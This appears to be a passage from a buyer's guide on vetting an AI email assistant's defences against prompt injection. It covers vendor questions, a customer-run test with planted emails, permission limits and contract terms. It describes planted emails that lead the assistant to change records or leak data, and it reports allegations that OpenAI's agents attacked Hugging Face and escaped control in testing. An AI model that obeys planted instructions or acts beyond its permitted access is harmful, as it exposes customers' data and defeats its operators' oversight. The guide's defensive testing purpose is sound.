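An auditor may have confirmed that an engineer approved the switch to a new model, but the engineer might have spent only five minutes on the decision. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommend independent assessments at least yearly and after significant changes, and suggest extra ones when new models are deployed. The wholesaler can ask whether the model provider follows these recommendations and whether the vendor also runs its own tests.

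### Questions for the vendor

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Which model version, settings, tools and filters did the testers attack, and which of these have changed? | A result for a different configuration may not apply |
| How many attempts did they make at each goal, and how many succeeded? | A percentage alone can describe a strong product or a weak one |
| Did the attackers know the defences and revise their attacks after failures? | Defences that stop fixed attacks often fail against adaptive ones |
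| What were the results with the filters off as well as on? | If most of the protection comes from a filter, a fault or a changed setting could remove it |
| Who ran the test, who paid, and what access did the testers have? | A team with one day and a chat window will miss things that a team with a month and full access would find |
| Which findings are still open, and did anyone try new attacks on the repaired ones? | "Fixed" may mean only that the original wording no longer works |
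| When was the last test, and which changes trigger the next one? | A yearly test can leave a new model untested for months |

The vendor may refuse to share the attack texts, but it has less reason to withhold the test dates and the number of attempts. If it cannot supply those, it may never have seen the full test report.

Customers who want a longer list can use the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), which vendors can fill in about themselves. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) gives its length as 320 questions, linked to 247 control objectives. At ten minutes a question, the questionnaire would take the vendor's staff about 53 hours. The wholesaler will probably get better answers if it selects the 20 or 30 questions most relevant to its four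 harms.

Some of the questions, such as whether the company reviews its audit policies every year, have little to do with attacks. The space for justifying each answer and providing evidence is more useful. The Cloud Security Alliance has also mapped its controls to AIUC-1, so a customer whose vendor holds that certificate can see where the two overlap.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) are for auditors who examine the customer rather than the vendor. Auditors using them should confirm that the customer does not rely only on its providers' audits, and that it asks for documents such as third-party assessments instead of accepting a vendor's word. Reports of adversarial tests should cover the relevant attacks and record what the vendor did about any weaknesses. The guidelines also call for a log of each model change, the reasons for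 it and its risks. This would help with the fourth harm, because a vendor with such a log can tell the wholesaler what changed since the red team's visit.

The wholesaler also has to judge the red team itself. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, offers criteria for this in *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*. The guide covers both simple chatbots and agents that use tools, and warns buyers about superficial "jailbreak-only" offers. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, many buyers struggle to tell whether a supplier can test how a real system behaves or only runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts.

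The email assistant uses tools, so a supplier that proposes only to type prompts into its chat window is offering the wrong test. CSET illustrates the point with the example of a bank that hires people to test its security. Testers need lockpicks to get past the doors, but lockpicks would look suspicious on someone trying to talk their way past the staff. If the testers' tools do not match the bank's main concerns, the bank may feel safer than it is. The wholesaler can therefore ask the vendor's red team how it would deliver an attack by email and how it would know that data had left the company.

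### A small test by the customer

OWASP's *AI security testing* divides the work into conventional penetration testing, checks that the model still does its normal job to an agreed standard, and attacks specific to AI. The vendor can supply the penetration testing, since the wholesaler has no access to the vendor's servers. The wholesaler is better placed to do the other two because it knows its own mail and records.

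It first needs the vendor's permission and a separate test account with the same model, filters and permissions as the real one. Staff then fill the account with invented customers whose names and numbers appear nowhere else, so that any leak is easy to recognise. They also set up an outside mailbox to play the attacker's. A week's plan might look like this:

| Harm | Test | Result that counts as a failure |
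|---|---|---|
| Planted email | 30 scenarios with different goals and hiding places, such as the email body, an attachment or an old thread, with 10 attempts at each | An invented record changes or reaches the outside mailbox |
| Restricted records | A trainee's account asks for 20 records it may not open, in 5 different ways | Any restricted detail appears in an answer |
| Other customers' data | Two test accounts, set up by the vendor as separate customers, search for each other's records 50 times | Either account finds anything |
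| Model update | All of the above, plus 200 ordinary emails, before and after the update | More attacks succeed, or more ordinary tasks fail |

Before counting any results, staff should check the logs to confirm that the assistant read the planted text. A test in which no attack succeeds is also stronger evidence if the same attacks succeed in, say, 12 of the 30 scenarios when the vendor's filter is off.

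If none of the 300 planted-email attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 1% per attempt. But because the test covers only 30 scenarios, up to about 10% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. The wholesaler could instead try 100 scenarios three times each, which would lower the bound on vulnerable scenarios to about 3%. But three attempts would often miss a weakness that takes persistence to exploit. If an attack works 5% of the time, ten attempts have a 40% chance of revealing it, while three have only a 14% chance.

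A clean result would justify a trial in which the assistant drafts replies for staff to send, but not letting it change bank details on its own, because the wholesaler's staff are not expert attackers and a single successful attack could be expensive. If one of the test attacks succeeds, the wholesaler should find out how the data got out, have the vendor close that route, and then try new variations of the attack.

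A test of 300 attacks can detect only a large change after a model update. If successful attacks rise from 3 to 9, the difference could easily be chance, because a gap at least that wide would appear about 15% of the time even if nothing had changed. A rise from 0 to 6 is much stronger evidence of a real change, because when successful attacks are this rare, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance only about 3% of the time.

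### Reducing the harm when the model is fooled

Suppose that ten planted emails a year still succeed. If the assistant can read all 40,000 records and write to anyone, one of those emails could leak the whole customer list. The wholesaler can ask the vendor to use ordinary code to ensure that, while handling an email, the assistant can open only the sender's record and reply only to the address already in it. A successful attack would then expose one record at most. If the attacker had forged a real customer's address, the reply would go to that customer.

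The vendor also has to block the less obvious routes by which data can leave, such as the web addresses that EchoLeak exploited. The limits would also delay some legitimate requests. For example, an accountant writing on behalf of three customers would have to wait for a member of staff, because the assistant could not open those customers' records.

Human approval works best for actions that are rare and hard to reverse. If the wholesaler gets ten requests a week to change bank details, an employee can phone each customer on the number already on file, which might take an hour in total. If staff had to approve all 500 record updates a day, they would soon click "yes" without reading. The approval screen should show the old and new details directly from the database, because a hijacked assistant could write a reassuring but false explanation.

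Logs can limit how long an attack lasts and how much work it takes to repair the damage, though they do not stop the attack itself. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for customers call for records of the model's inputs and outputs, including the user, the time and the model version, and for a way to trace any output that triggers an action. If the wholesaler discovers that a planted email changed a record, staff can search for the same email in other inboxes and reverse every change it caused. Without the logs, they might have to check all 40,000 records. The logs will also contain private email, so the wholesaler should restrict access to them and delete them on schedule.

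### Terms for the contract

The wholesaler's evidence applies to the product as it was when tested, so the contract should cover later changes. The same guidelines tell auditors to look for service agreements that allow only changes the customer has explicitly authorised. This is unrealistic for an online product with a thousand customers, because the vendor cannot wait for them all to agree. A more practical term would require 30 days' notice before the vendor changes the model, standing instructions, tools or filters, and let the wholesaler switch off the affected features until it has repeated its test. Urgent security repairs need an exception, with notice afterwards.

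The notice is useful only if the wholesaler has a record of the configuration it approved. The guidelines list what this record should include, such as the model version, user roles, connected data sources, filter settings and logging. They also recommend a tested way to return to an earlier version that worked. The vendor may not be able to offer this for long if the model provider retires old models, so the wholesaler should ask how much warning the vendor gets before a model is retired.

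A right to test should let the wholesaler attack its own test account without breaking the vendor's terms of use, and share the results with an outside expert. The vendor can reasonably forbid tests that might disrupt other customers. The vendor should also confirm that the model provider allows the testing, because the provider might otherwise mistake it for abuse and suspend the account.

Whether a vendor must notify the customer of an incident depends on how the contract defines one. Many contracts refer to "unauthorised access", which may not cover a hijacked assistant because it uses an authorised account. The wholesaler should ask for wording that also covers actions the assistant takes because of an outsider's instructions, and for a fixed deadline such as 72 hours. The vendor should also have to report incidents at the model provider once it learns of them.

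The contract's liability terms determine how much of a loss the vendor must pay. Suppose the subscription costs $30,000 a year and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. If a leak costs the wholesaler $400,000 in legal fees, notices to customers and lost orders, the wholesaler will bear at least $370,000 of that. It can ask for a higher limit for data leaks or buy its own insurance. It can also have the vendor's most important statements written into the contract, for example that the assistant cannot send mail to addresses outside the customer's records. If such a statement turns out to be false, the wholesaler has a claim for breach of contract and does not have to argue about what a salesperson meant.

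### What public enforcement can add

In the United States, a vendor that misleads customers about security can also face government action. In testimony to a Senate committee, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the national consumer protection agency, described its broad mandate to protect Americans from "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase, even if the company did not intend this. A vendor that holds only an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate would take a risk by claiming to be "certified against prompt injection", whereas "enterprise-grade security" is so vague that it would be hard to prove false.

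The FTC has applied this rule to ordinary security claims. In 2025 it settled a case against GoDaddy, which hosts websites for many small businesses, over allegations that it had misled customers about its security. The order required a security programme and regular outside assessments but imposed no fine. Cases like this can improve a vendor's behaviour but do little for a customer who has already lost data.

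In October 2026, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that each company received a 50-page demand covering security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The agency could then compare what the companies promised with what happened. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies. A subpoena requests evidence, and the FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

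On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community, and for violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and similar incidents. It alleges that OpenAI made misleading assurances to customers and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

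Even if California wins, the wholesaler will learn little about planted emails. The complaint is mainly about experimental models, and California acknowledges in it that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases. The legal argument matters more, because if the court accepts that general assurances about safeguards can mislead customers, vendors will have a stronger reason to make narrower claims they can support. Meanwhile, the wholesaler should keep dated copies of the vendor's web pages, sales documents and questionnaire answers as evidence for any later dispute.

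### What a small customer can do first

A firm with ten employees cannot do all of this. It has no security team, and a basic commissioned test, which Forrester prices at $25,000, may cost more than the assistant. Much of the Cloud Security Alliance's guidance also assumes a large organisation. For instance, its guidelines for customers include checking whether the company analyses app store reviews for complaints about its AI. A small firm also usually has to accept the vendor's standard contract.

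The firm should begin by limiting the assistant's permissions, because this takes little effort and still helps if every other judgement is wrong. It can connect only one mailbox at first, let the assistant draft replies but not send them, and give it read-only access to as few records as possible. The lack of these settings is a good reason to choose another product.

Next, if the vendor agrees, the customer can spend an afternoon sending 20 harmless test emails with planted instructions to a trial account that contains only invented data. If the assistant follows 20% of such instructions, the customer has a 99% chance of seeing it follow at least one. If it follows 1%, the customer will probably see none followed. The test is therefore likely to expose a very weak product but can't show that a product is strong.

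The firm can then ask the vendor three questions from the list above: which version the testers attacked, how many attempts succeeded, and what triggers the next test. Several small customers of the same vendor could ask together, or share the cost of an outside test through a trade association. A small firm that subscribes monthly can also leave if an update makes the product worse, which gives it some of the protection that a larger firm would negotiate.

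Public registries can save buyers some work if they check what each entry covers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Industry Leadership* page lists BusinessVault AI, a document assistant for small businesses, which joined in August 2026. Its entry uses the alliance's general cloud questionnaire, not the AI version, so a buyer would still need to ask about planted instructions. The entry also describes the product's extra AI controls, including confirmation, as optional, so the buyer would need to check whether they are switched on.
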